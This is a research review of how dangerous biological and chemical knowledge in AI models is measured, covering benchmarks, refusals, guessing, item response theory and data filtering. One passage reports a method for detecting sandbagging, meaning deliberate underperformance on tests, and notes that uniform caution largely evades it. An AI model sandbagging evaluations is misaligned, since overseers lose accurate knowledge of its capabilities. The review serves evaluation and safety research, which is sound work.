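OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early threat-derived test. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents, to cover what OpenAI considered the five main stages of creating a biological threat. Lists of this kind can include practical matters that no biology course teaches. But they contain only the routes their makers foresaw, so they may omit general scientific knowledge that would help someone along a different route. Outsiders can seldom check these lists because their makers have to keep them partly secret.

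One way to measure a test's coverage is to compare it with a curriculum. Anyone can make this comparison, and a curriculum includes subjects that nobody has yet connected with a weapon. MMLU's biology questions follow this approach, since MMLU is divided into academic subjects. But most of a curriculum is harmless, so a test may achieve high coverage mainly through questions that have no bearing on misuse. A curriculum also omits knowledge that people gain only by working in a laboratory.

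WMDP's developers started with threat models, but Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, think the questions often resemble a science quiz. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes WMDP's biology questions in its tests of hazardous knowledge, and considers that knowledge relevant mainly to the ideation and design phases of an attack. A score of 100% on such tests need not indicate how much a model could help with the later phases.

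Several benchmarks start from laboratory work instead:

- LAB-Bench includes searching the literature, understanding laboratory protocols and interpreting figures.
- BioLP-bench gives the model a protocol that someone has altered and asks it to find the mistake.
- The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, asks how to solve practical problems in virology experiments.
- Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, had models write protocols for common laboratory techniques.

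Tests like these are closer to practice than a syllabus is, but they omit steps outside the laboratory, such as choosing a target or avoiding detection. A hundred questions about laboratory problems might cover nearly every entry on a list of techniques, but most would probably fall under Production, one of the Schema's nine categories.

Tests that resemble laboratory work aren't necessarily relevant to misuse either. One part of LAB-Bench asks the model to spot errors that the test's makers introduced into public protocols. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could read the correct version. They consider VCT much more informative, because its writers chose practical questions whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own areas.

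*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides its biology prompts into three sets: 249 on the most dangerous topics, 149 on dual-use research, and 144 on related biology that a model should always answer. Each set is divided into themes, and each theme into categories. BioTIER measures whether a model refuses, so it doesn't show what a model knows, but its team did more than most to look for gaps in coverage. After 15 experts had written the first prompts, the team checked which themes, types of organism and kinds of question were missing, and the experts wrote more prompts to cover them.

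This procedure guarantees high test coverage of BioTIER's own list. It can't reveal a theme that the team left off the list, and the same is true of the Schema.

RAND has also benchmarked leading models on a range of biological and chemical tasks. According to Marshall and colleagues, it found that the models have substantial expertise with possible dual uses. This finding concerns how well the models did on the tasks. Measuring what share of the two subjects the tasks cover would require a list of the knowledge in each, and even a wide range of tasks can all miss the same part of a subject.

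### Public tests saturate and private ones are hard to judge

Ho and Berg work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. In June 2025 they examined how eight developers tested for biological risk and found problems with both public and private tests.

Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common were VCT and parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP, all of which are publicly described. Readers can see what such benchmarks cover and use them to compare models from different companies, but models had quickly approached the top score on nearly all of them. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks and found large improvements between late 2022 and April 2025. A forum summary of the work lists three benchmarks that showed signs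 of saturation, including the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP.

VCT was the main exception to saturation in 2025. SecureBio, which developed VCT, has since tested an unreleased model that beat every human expert on SecureBio's static tests, so harder questions have delayed saturation for only a limited time. Ellison and colleagues also found saturation more widely.

Ho and Berg argued that readers had little choice but to trust the developer on most of the remaining tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a typical description, from a company that had developed "an internal benchmark of benign and restricted biology and chemistry related queries". The description gives the two subjects, but not which parts of them the benchmark covers or how many questions it has.

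Ho and Berg give the example of a trial that Anthropic ran with Claude Opus 4. The baseline score, for people who used only the internet, was 25%, and Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk. That would be a score of 125%, which is possible only if scores can go above 100%, and Anthropic didn't give the range. Disclosing the range would have given little help to a terrorist. Ho and Berg concluded that concern about hazards explains some of the secrecy but probably not all of it. Developers also have an incentive to test or report too little, because alarming results could oblige them to add safeguards.

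The case for secrecy is nevertheless serious. Ackerman and colleagues think their ordered list of 117 tasks could help someone plan an attack, so only vetted users can see it. They have also withheld details of the last four categories, which contain 11 of the 27 elements and 43 of the tasks. Secrecy protects the test as well, since developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

Results for single entries can be more sensitive than the list itself. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and found one dangerous theme on which most of the models answered every prompt. This theme accounted for 42–45% of the prompts that the four most cautious models should have refused but answered. Marshall and colleagues published the figures without naming the theme, because naming it would show attackers where safeguards were weakest. A coverage report on a knowledge test would pose the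 same problem if it listed the dangerous topics a model had mastered.

Secrecy also makes it harder to ensure safety, because outsiders can't find the gaps in a test if they know nothing about its contents. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. People who doubt the danger also criticize the evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that existing studies were often speculative or limited in method. Private tests do little to address these criticisms.

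On balance, Ho and Berg are right that developers could disclose more. The dangerous details are mostly the questions, answers and precise tasks, while a test's size and scoring range reveal little. Broad counts are often safe to publish too. The Schema gives the number of tasks and queries in each category but withholds almost all of the tasks, and Reflection AI published a breakdown, by subject area, of a test of its model's willingness to help with biological attacks.

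### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drafted it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, AI companies and other organisations. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which range from a test's relevance to how the developer interpreted the results. For each criterion, a developer's report on a model gets one point, half a point or none.

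To limit hazards, STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details without losing points. They must give those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. They can also black out the dangerous parts of an example question if readers can still see how complex it is. In their illustration, McCaslin and colleagues hide the organism, the genetic changes and the laboratory steps, but keep the structure of the question and state where it ranks in difficulty.

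Three of the criteria bear directly on what a test covers:

- The report should say which capability the test measures and which threat model it relates to, including the type of attacker. For full credit, it should also mention any major limits on the test's relevance.
- It should give at least one example item with an answer, and say whether the example is representative in difficulty and relevance.
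- It should state the number of items. If the developer used only part of a longer test, it should say how it chose that part.

Using only some of a test's questions can change what its score means. A developer that keeps only the hardest questions makes a low score more likely, and one that keeps only the questions on a single technique may make the test more relevant to one threat but leave the rest of the subject untested.

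These criteria would have dealt with many of Ho and Berg's complaints, but none of the 28 requires a coverage figure, the list that the items came from, or the number of items on each topic. Under STREAM, a developer could report that a test has 48 questions and provide a typical one without revealing whether 40 of them concerned the same technique. A developer might volunteer such a concentration as a limit on the test's relevance, as in one of McCaslin and colleagues' model answers, in which the developer reports that about 30% of the questions in an imagined test concern a narrow group of techniques that most attackers wouldn't use.

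STREAM also measures only how well a developer reports a test. A narrow or badly designed test can receive a full score if the report describes it openly. When the sensitive details go to an independent party, the public depends on that party to notice what the test leaves out, and the party would need its own list of biological and chemical knowledge to do so.

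## When a model counts as knowing something

A figure for model coverage depends on the standard a model must meet on each entry. That standard is hard to set because testers see only a model's replies, and a model can guess correctly or withhold an answer it knows. A test could therefore cover every entry on a good list and still mismeasure what the model knows.

### Learned, disclosed and refused knowledge

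A model has *learned* something if training stored it in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model *discloses* that knowledge if it provides it when asked, and *refuses* if it declines, usually because the developer trained it to. Some companies also seem to run filters outside the model, which can block an entire reply from reaching the user.

Many scores treat a refusal the same as a lack of knowledge. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 3,773 multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry to 12 commercial models. A correct answer scored one, and a wrong, empty or unreadable reply scored zero. A refusal would also score zero, since it doesn't select an option. Jin and colleagues define their knowledge score as what a model discloses when asked directly, and the scoring is reasonable for that purpose because a user gets nothing from a blocked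 answer. But the score can be well below what the model has learned, and it could rise as soon as the company relaxed its filter.

In Jin and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 84.7% of the biology questions correctly, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 answered only 78.4%, although it did better in chemistry (78.6%, up from 71.2%). The newer model got about 120 fewer biology questions right, too many to attribute to chance. It may know less biology, or safeguards may have blocked more of its answers. Readers can't tell which, because Jin and colleagues don't report how many replies to these questions were refusals or empty.

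According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, some newer models score below older ones in the same family on a combined index of biology benchmarks because developers have added safeguards that refuse risky tasks. Scores are still rising overall, even when SecureBio counts refusals against the models.

Other analysts treat WMDP as a safety benchmark and reverse the scoring, so a model gets credit for not providing hazardous knowledge. Ai2, a research institute, found that models with stronger general reasoning tended to score lower under this scheme. The scheme gives the same credit to a model that doesn't know an answer and to one that knows it but refuses, although the second could disclose the answer if its safeguards failed.

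Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, refuses 20 and returns nothing for the other 10. It has disclosed 60% of the answers. It was right on 86% of the questions it answered, but this could overstate how much it knows if it refused the hardest ones. If none of its correct answers were guesses, it might know anywhere from 60 to 90 of the answers, a range that the 60% figure alone doesn't show.

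Refusals and empty replies also need separate counts because they can have different causes. Jin and colleagues did separate them for another set of 200 open-ended questions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to answer 23% of these. It refused 3.5% in words and gave empty replies to the other 19.5%. GPT-5.4 refused 11%, always in words. Jin and colleagues attribute empty replies mainly to filters on the companies' servers, but technical faults unrelated to knowledge or safety can also cause them. Repeating the questions that got empty replies might have identified some of these faults, but Jin and colleagues didn't do so.

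Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing a model with its safeguards off, as SpaceXAI did when it ran Grok 4.6 on WMDP, but outside researchers often have access only to the public version.

### Guessing, answer clues and exposure to the test

Scores can also be too high. A model that knows half the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest will score about 62.5%, because a quarter of its guesses will be right. To estimate the share it knows, a tester can subtract 25 points from the score and divide by 0.75. On the chemistry questions in FUSE, GPT-3.5-Turbo's 44.0% becomes about 25%, and GPT-5.5's 79.5% becomes about 73%. This correction is rough because it assumes a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but a model can often rule out one or two options.

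Guessing is a bigger problem when each entry on a list has only one question. With one four-option question for each of the 227 techniques in ATT&CK, a model that knew nothing would get credit for about 57 techniques. Requiring three correct answers out of three would reduce that to three or four. But a stricter standard also misses more real knowledge, since a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would then pass only 73% of the entries.

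The options in a multiple-choice question can give away the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. It also reports that three language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the options without the questions. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed blindly and independently, all three would have been right on about 20.

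Memorised test questions probably don't explain this result, because the model that scored highest, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. O'Brien and colleagues set aside all 405 questions, which removes those with clues but probably also some that test real knowledge. A model that picks the only true statement among four options is using knowledge of biology, even if it isn't shown the question.

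Contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, is harder to detect. FUSE's questions come from two public collections of science questions and a set of Chinese college-entrance questions, and all 12 models may have been trained on some of them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't measure this. WMDP has been public since 2024, so any later model may have been trained on it too.

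A model that has memorised the answer to a test question knows that fact, but its answer is poor evidence of whether it knows the rest of the topic the question was meant to sample. Replacing the questions regularly helps, although scores on the new questions may not be comparable with scores on the old ones. Jin and colleagues plan to keep the same subset of questions in every version of the test to link the scores, but so far they have tried this only on simulated data.

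### Difficulty and ability on one scale

A percentage gives the same credit for an easy question as for a hard one. Item response theory, which Ellison and colleagues also used, takes difficulty into account. In FUSE's version, the probability P that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. The 0.25 is a guessing floor, because even the weakest model should get a four-option question right a quarter of the time. When ability equals difficulty, P is 62.5%, halfway between the floor and certainty. A model one unit above the difficulty has an 80% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit below has a 45% chance. Ability here summarizes a model's answers to these questions, so it has no meaning beyond what they test.

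Jin and colleagues calculate difficulty from p, the share of the models that answered the question correctly:

b = ln((1 − p) / (p − 0.25))

If 62.5% of the models answer correctly, 1 − p and p − 0.25 both equal 0.375. Their ratio is 1, whose natural logarithm is 0, so the difficulty is 0. With 12 models, p can't be exactly 62.5%, but seven or eight correct answers come close.

| Models correct, of 12 | Share correct | Difficulty |
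|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | −6.6 |
| 10 | 83% | −1.3 |
| 8 | 67% | −0.2 |
| 7 | 58% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 33% | 2.1 |
| 3 or fewer | 25% or less | 6.6 |

The extreme values are artificial because the formula breaks down when p is 25% or less, or exactly 100%, and Jin and colleagues replace such values with 25.1% and 99.9%, respectively. The jump from 2.1 to 6.6 comes from this adjustment and doesn't mean that questions become much harder at that point. A panel of 12 also allows only ten possible difficulties for all 3,773 questions.

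A model's ability is the value of θ that makes its whole pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Two models with the same number of correct answers can therefore have different abilities. The one that answered the easier questions correctly gets the higher ability, because a correct answer to a question far above a model's level is probably a guess. Jin and colleagues then shift the scale so that their panel's average ability is 0.

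These calculations hardly changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between ability and plain accuracy was 0.986 in biology and 1.000 in chemistry, where 1 means an identical order. The main benefit for FUSE is a standard error for each ability, between 0.09 and 0.16 units. Each model also helps set the difficulties used to judge it, but leaving the model out of that step barely changed the ranking.

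Refusals can also distort the difficulty estimates. Suppose ten of the 12 models know an answer but safeguards stop three of them from giving it. The question's estimated difficulty rises from −1.3 to 0.2, and the three models lose credit for something they know. This is most likely to happen with the most hazardous questions, which may therefore look harder than they are.

FUSE's formula also assumes that all questions have the same *discrimination*, which is how sharply a question separates models above its difficulty from models below it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on eight benchmarks of safe behaviour and rejected it for all of them. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also describes wide differences in discrimination. The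 assumption is probably wrong for FUSE's questions too, in which case the formula gives a badly worded question as much weight as a good one.

Jin and colleagues had little choice, because 12 models are too few to produce separate estimates for 3,773 questions. Such estimates are unstable even with far more models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their panel in half and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half. On one benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical constraints that discourage extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

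### What FUSE's total score measures

Most of FUSE's questions are about ordinary science. Jin and colleagues sorted the questions into 18 classes of dual-use capability, using a model to help with the labels and people to settle unclear cases. Two classes cover general biology and chemistry, which they call prerequisite science.

| Class | Questions |
|---|---|
| General biology | 1,936 |
| General chemistry | 1,533 |
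| Chemical safety | 137 |
| Toxicology | 108 |
| Biosafety | 32 |
| Decontamination | 12 |
| Six other classes together | 15 |
| The remaining six classes | 0 |

Only 304 questions (8%) are specific to a hazard, and only 138 (3.7%) reach "enabling" or "direct", the two more specific levels of Jin and colleagues' scale. Twelve of the 18 classes have at least one question, so test coverage is 67%, but four in five hazard-specific questions are about chemical safety or toxicology. Chemical synthesis has one question and chemical warfare agents have two.

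Jin and colleagues argue that prerequisite science belongs in the test because a non-expert attacker lacks it. This is a fair point, but most students of these subjects would learn the same material. Jin and colleagues also scored the models on the smaller sets to see how much the mixture matters. The table gives the scores for seven of the 12 models.

| Model | All 3,773 | The 304 hazard-specific | The 138 more specific |
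|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 78.0% | 71.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 82.2% | 75.7% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 78.6% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 73.7% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.6% | 53.6% | 50.0% |

The models rank similarly on the 304 questions and on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Models that are good at chemistry in general tend to do well on its hazardous parts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro moves from fourth place to first and GPT-5.5 from first to third, but they are only 1.3 points, or four questions, apart on the 304 questions, which could easily be chance.

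The drop in each model's score is more informative than the change in which model ranks first. Kimi K3 scores almost 15 points lower on the 138 questions than on the full set, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores about one point lower. A total score therefore overstates specific knowledge much more for some models than for others. Refusals may explain some of these drops, because safeguards are most likely to block the most specific questions.

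A total score also depends very little on the hazard-specific knowledge that testers care about most. If GPT-5.5 had guessed blindly on all 304 hazard-specific questions, its total would have fallen only from 84.0% to about 79.7%, still slightly above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. A developer could therefore remove nearly all of a model's hazard-specific knowledge without lowering its total much.

Chemistry also accounts for 265 of the check's 304 questions, and the 39 on biology are too few to support a separate ranking. FUSE's total is a reasonable guide to which models know more biology and chemistry, but to judge hazardous knowledge, readers need the separate scores and more questions in the neglected classes.

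### Saturated tests

Item response theory also explains why a saturated test stops being useful. A question gives the most information about models whose ability is near its difficulty. Under FUSE's formula, a question of difficulty 0 gives about 11 times as much information about a model with ability 0 as about one with ability 4. A tester would need about 11 times as many such questions to measure the stronger model equally well. Questions that are far too hard are even less useful, because most of the correct answers are guesses.

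*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a study of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, uses 90% as the threshold for saturation. Grok 4.6 has reached that threshold on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, but not on its chemistry questions.

Some tests are saturated from the start. Jin and colleagues tried FUSE on cybersecurity with 75 public multiple-choice questions and three models. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which dates from March 2023, and GPT-4o each got 74 right, and DeepSeek-V3 got all 75. They reported plain accuracy because item response theory is of little use when scores are this high. A perfect score from a newer model would be almost no evidence of progress.

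In RAND's analysis, Ellison and colleagues examined what AI can do now that it couldn't do before, using item response theory and a taxonomy for interpreting the benchmarks. The combination is sensible because the statistics can identify the tasks that still separate models, but someone has to judge whether those tasks matter for real attacks. They found that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks, which is worrying only to the extent that the theory linking those tasks to risk is right.

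Averages can hide gains of this kind. Suppose a test has 90 easy questions that every leading model answers and ten hard ones. If a model goes from answering two of the hard questions to answering six, its score on them triples, but its total score rises only from 92% to 96%. Ho and Berg add that even tests of practical laboratory skills leave out many real-world complications, so it is hard to say what saturation means for the risk of an attack.

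A question that no longer separates models can still be useful for measuring coverage. If every model answers it correctly, that is evidence that each of them knows that part of the subject, and if every model fails, they may all share a gap in their knowledge. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions with no variation before their analysis, which is right for comparing models, but someone measuring coverage would want to keep them.

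The conflict is greater for shortened tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, could estimate the full score on some benchmarks, cutting the number of questions by 97–99%. This is very useful for checking a model repeatedly during development. But ten questions can cover only a few entries on a long list, so a shortened test could reproduce a benchmark's total score almost perfectly while leaving most of its topics untested. The method also gives different models different questions.

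### One score for several abilities

FUSE's formula gives each model one ability per subject, which makes sense only if the questions measure much the same thing. To examine whether this holds for safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 questions across eight benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Others test whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, whether it tells the truth, and how it handles harm in context. These benchmarks score safe behaviour as correct, so they measure behaviour more than knowledge.

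The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for a smaller number of underlying factors. For the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The first two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

An average over the eight benchmarks would be hard to interpret. Two of them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, rank models almost identically (a correlation of 0.89), so an average counts nearly the same behaviour twice. Both are negatively correlated with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores to models that answer harmless requests. A model that refuses more of everything scores higher on the first two and lower on the third.

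The benchmarks' labels weren't a reliable guide to what they measured. Do-Not-Answer is supposed to test refusal, but it grouped with a test of truthfulness. One of the statistical checks favoured two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't clearly decide between two and three. The evidence against a single factor is much stronger.

Dual-use knowledge may not have the same three factors. But the study gives a good reason to keep refusals out of a knowledge score, because how strictly a model refuses can vary separately from other things a test measures.

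Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used item response theory to look for *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones has an unusual pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. They instructed models to be extremely cautious, either on all the questions or only on some, and checked whether the pattern of answers revealed the caution. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the method caught 90% of cases in which the caution applied to one category of harm and 97% of those in which a particular phrase triggered it. It caught only 35% of cases in which the model was cautious throughout, because the answers then resemble those of an ordinary model with a different ability.

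These changes in refusal were instructed, and a model that had learned to hide knowledge might be harder to detect. The method would also have trouble telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, because a model that had never learned virology would show an equally unusual pattern, failing easy virology questions while passing hard questions on other subjects.

### Models trained without the knowledge

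To find out whether a test detects real ignorance, researchers need a model they know is ignorant. O'Brien and colleagues came close by training models from scratch without texts on dual-use biology. They compiled 6,178 technical terms from papers related to WMDP. A strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. In a weaker version, a text classifier restored some documents in the final phase, reducing the share removed there to 5.0%.

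Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues did not separately train the models to follow instructions or refuse requests, so learned refusals are unlikely to explain a low score. They tested the models on all of WMDP's biology questions, and also separately on the 405 that other models could answer from the options alone and on the remaining 868.

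They also ran a version that didn't show the model the answer options. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counted a question as correct if the right answer had the highest probability. Random guessing would still score 25%. They excluded 197 questions that make sense only when the options are visible.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
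|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 answerable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 without visible options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The test detects the missing knowledge, since filtering lowered every biology score and left general performance about the same. But the strongly filtered model still got 40% of the full set right. A tester who corrected only for blind guessing would conclude that it knew about 20% of the answers, even though the same model scored no better than chance when it wasn't shown the answer options.

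The version without options was also harder for the unfiltered model, which scored only 36% despite being trained on the relevant texts, so it isn't simply the better test. That model may have learned some answers well enough to recognise them but not well enough to make them the most probable. The filtered models probably had some relevant knowledge too, because general biology helps with some questions and a list of terms can't catch every relevant document. The experiment therefore can't show exactly how much of the 40% comes from clues and how much from remaining knowledge.

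O'Brien and colleagues considered another explanation: that the filter had removed so many exam-style documents that the models were less used to multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those that contained the listed terms. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore explains little of the difference.

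The experiment also compared missing knowledge with suppressed knowledge. Some models were trained on all the data and then given a safeguard that scrambles their internal activity on hazardous topics. They scored slightly lower than the filtered models on the multiple-choice questions, so a tester might have concluded that they knew less. But after further training on unrelated Wikipedia text, their biology scores soon recovered, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The suppressed models had still learned the material, but the first test couldn't detect it.

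A model may be able to pass on information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions with the help of another model, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when they were given the summary with the question. A model that can search the web could therefore disclose such information, and a test without search would show only that the model didn't know it.

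## Knowing about an action and being able to carry it out

A model that answers every question about an attack technique may still be unable to perform it, because knowing facts about an action is different from being able to do it well. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) called the first knowing *that* and the second knowing *how*, which people show by doing the thing.

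Ryle gives the example of a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player might be able to recite them all and still play badly, because the right maxim doesn't occur to him in time or because he can't see how to apply it. Ryle argues that another fact, about how to apply the maxim, wouldn't solve the problem. The player would then need to know how to apply that fact too, and so on without end, so at some point a person must simply be able to act.

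Most academic philosophers since Ryle have agreed that knowing how to do something and knowing facts about it are largely independent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. The opposing view, intellectualism, is that knowing how consists of knowing the right sort of facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson set off the current debate with an intellectualist account in 2001, according to *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021). Testers don't have to settle the debate, because even if knowing the right facts would amount to an ability, the facts they can put into a test question may not be the right ones.

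Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained why some knowledge is hard to put into words. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even have a wrong idea of how she does it. Medical students read lists of symptoms in textbooks but can't use them until they have practised at the bedside. Polanyi also mentions Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of him walking. A learner therefore has to work out by his own effort what instructions leave out.

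Some kinds of tacit knowledge are easier to pass on than others. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) describes three kinds. *Somatic* knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette. *Weak* tacit knowledge could be put into words but is poorly documented, such as small adjustments to a laboratory protocol. *Communal* knowledge is spread among specialists in different fields. The paper predicts that AI assistants will help with the weak and communal kinds but help little with the somatic kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also states that current systems can supply some tacit knowledge, and that they can help with troubleshooting over live video and audio.

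### Learning by trial and error

A serious objection to drawing a firm line between facts and ability is that a capable agent may not need the skill at the start, because it can try something, look at the result and try again. Ryle and Polanyi both leave room for this. Ryle describes students of logic who learn a formula by heart and only later find out how to use it, and Polanyi thought that a learner who succeeds has discovered something the teacher couldn't tell him. An agent still has to know how to learn from a failure, but that one general ability might let it learn many techniques.

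The usefulness of trial and error depends on how quickly and clearly failures show. A faulty program usually fails within seconds and often produces an error message. An experiment with living cells may use up scarce material, and if it fails, the failure may take days to appear and have no obvious cause. The objection is therefore strongest in cybersecurity and in biological work done on a computer, and weakest in laboratory work.

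Even someone with the skill faces physical obstacles. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues that access to information is only one part of the risk, since harm requires someone to make and release a biological agent. Li and colleagues had already responded to a similar objection to knowledge tests, that materials and equipment are the real bottleneck. They argued that automation and outsourcing may make these easier to get, that some knowledge helps people work around shortages, and that knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected damage even if shortages persist. These are good reasons to test knowledge, but they do not show that a knowledge score measures ability.

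Tests can measure ability more directly by requiring the model to do more. The model may have to recognise a right answer, write instructions for someone else, choose a suitable tool, or complete a task itself in a controlled environment. A model could pass 80% of a list's entries by the first standard and 20% by the last, so testers need to state which standard they used when they report a model's coverage.

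### Recognising a right answer

OpenAI has tried to test tacit knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two types. To answer the tacit knowledge questions, a person would have to work in the field or track down the scientists who wrote the relevant papers. Only people who have tried the protocol know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. Every model tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile score for experts with PhDs, but none scored above the experts' consensus score of 80%.

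OpenAI has never published the questions, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. But question writers can only use knowledge that someone has put into words. The test therefore covers weak tacit knowledge at most, and a high score would not show that a model could guide a beginner through the physical work.

Models have since far outscored individual experts on questions of this type. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which also covers tacit knowledge, and outscored all of SecureBio's experts.

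In cybersecurity, models' knowledge of procedures seems patchier than their knowledge of facts. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) divides what a professional should know into 345 points. The models it tested reached the expected standard on 241 points and came close on another 35, together 80% of the list. These were mostly facts and concepts, along with some common procedures. On 40 of the remaining 69 points, the models answered between 80% and 90% of the questions correctly. Procedures were the largest group among those 40, with 18 points. The models only had to answer questions, so they had trouble with some procedures even without having to carry them out.

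### Writing instructions

A model that writes instructions has to produce the steps itself rather than choose from a list of options. Persaud and colleagues at RAND asked 11 models for the steps in common laboratory procedures that could also help someone make stand-ins for biological threats. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest, and models with better general reasoning tended to do better. The researchers concluded that a model can provide relevant instructions. Both top-scoring models were already old when RAND published the study in June 2025, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

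The grading method has held up better. Another language model marked each answer against a rubric, and early checks suggested it graded about as well as human experts. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, name the cost of human graders as one of the main obstacles to testing at scale, so a reliable automatic grader would be very useful. But Persaud and colleagues wanted a more rigorous check of the model's grading accuracy, and they hadn't worked out how a rubric should treat the order and clarity of the steps. This matters in a laboratory because an answer that includes every step but swaps two of them could earn most of the marks and still ruin the experiment.

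*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) sets a harder writing task. The model must extend or change a published protocol at a scientist's request and explain its answer. The 149 tasks are based on 96 protocols from nine areas of laboratory biology. A grader model scores each criterion separately, which makes it harder for a fluent answer to earn marks for things it leaves out. In a trial, a second grader model's scores were not significantly different, but both graders could still give high marks to a protocol that would fail at the bench.

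Neither study has anyone follow the instructions. A person who did would have to bridge the gap Polanyi described, which a beginner might not manage. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) adds that benchmarks don't show whether a beginner could get expert help from a model.

### Choosing a tool

Much of modern biology depends on specialised software, for instance to predict a protein's shape or design a new protein. This software usually takes expertise to operate, which keeps many people from misusing it. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents remove that barrier. They used seven models from early 2026, four closed (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and three with downloadable parameters (DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6).

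The first part of the study has 61 questions. In 32 of them, the agent has to name a tool that performs a certain function, such as generating protein structures. The other 29 describe a biological goal that carries some risk, and the agent has to identify which tool would serve it. Each agent could search the web. It answered every question three times in an open-ended format and three times with a list of 53 tools to choose from. An agent guessing at random from the list would score only a few per cent.

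Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the questions about functions when given the options, and all seven scored slightly lower without them. On the questions about goals, many scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals and content filters caused part of the drop, especially for the closed models, but scores also fell for models that answered nearly every question.

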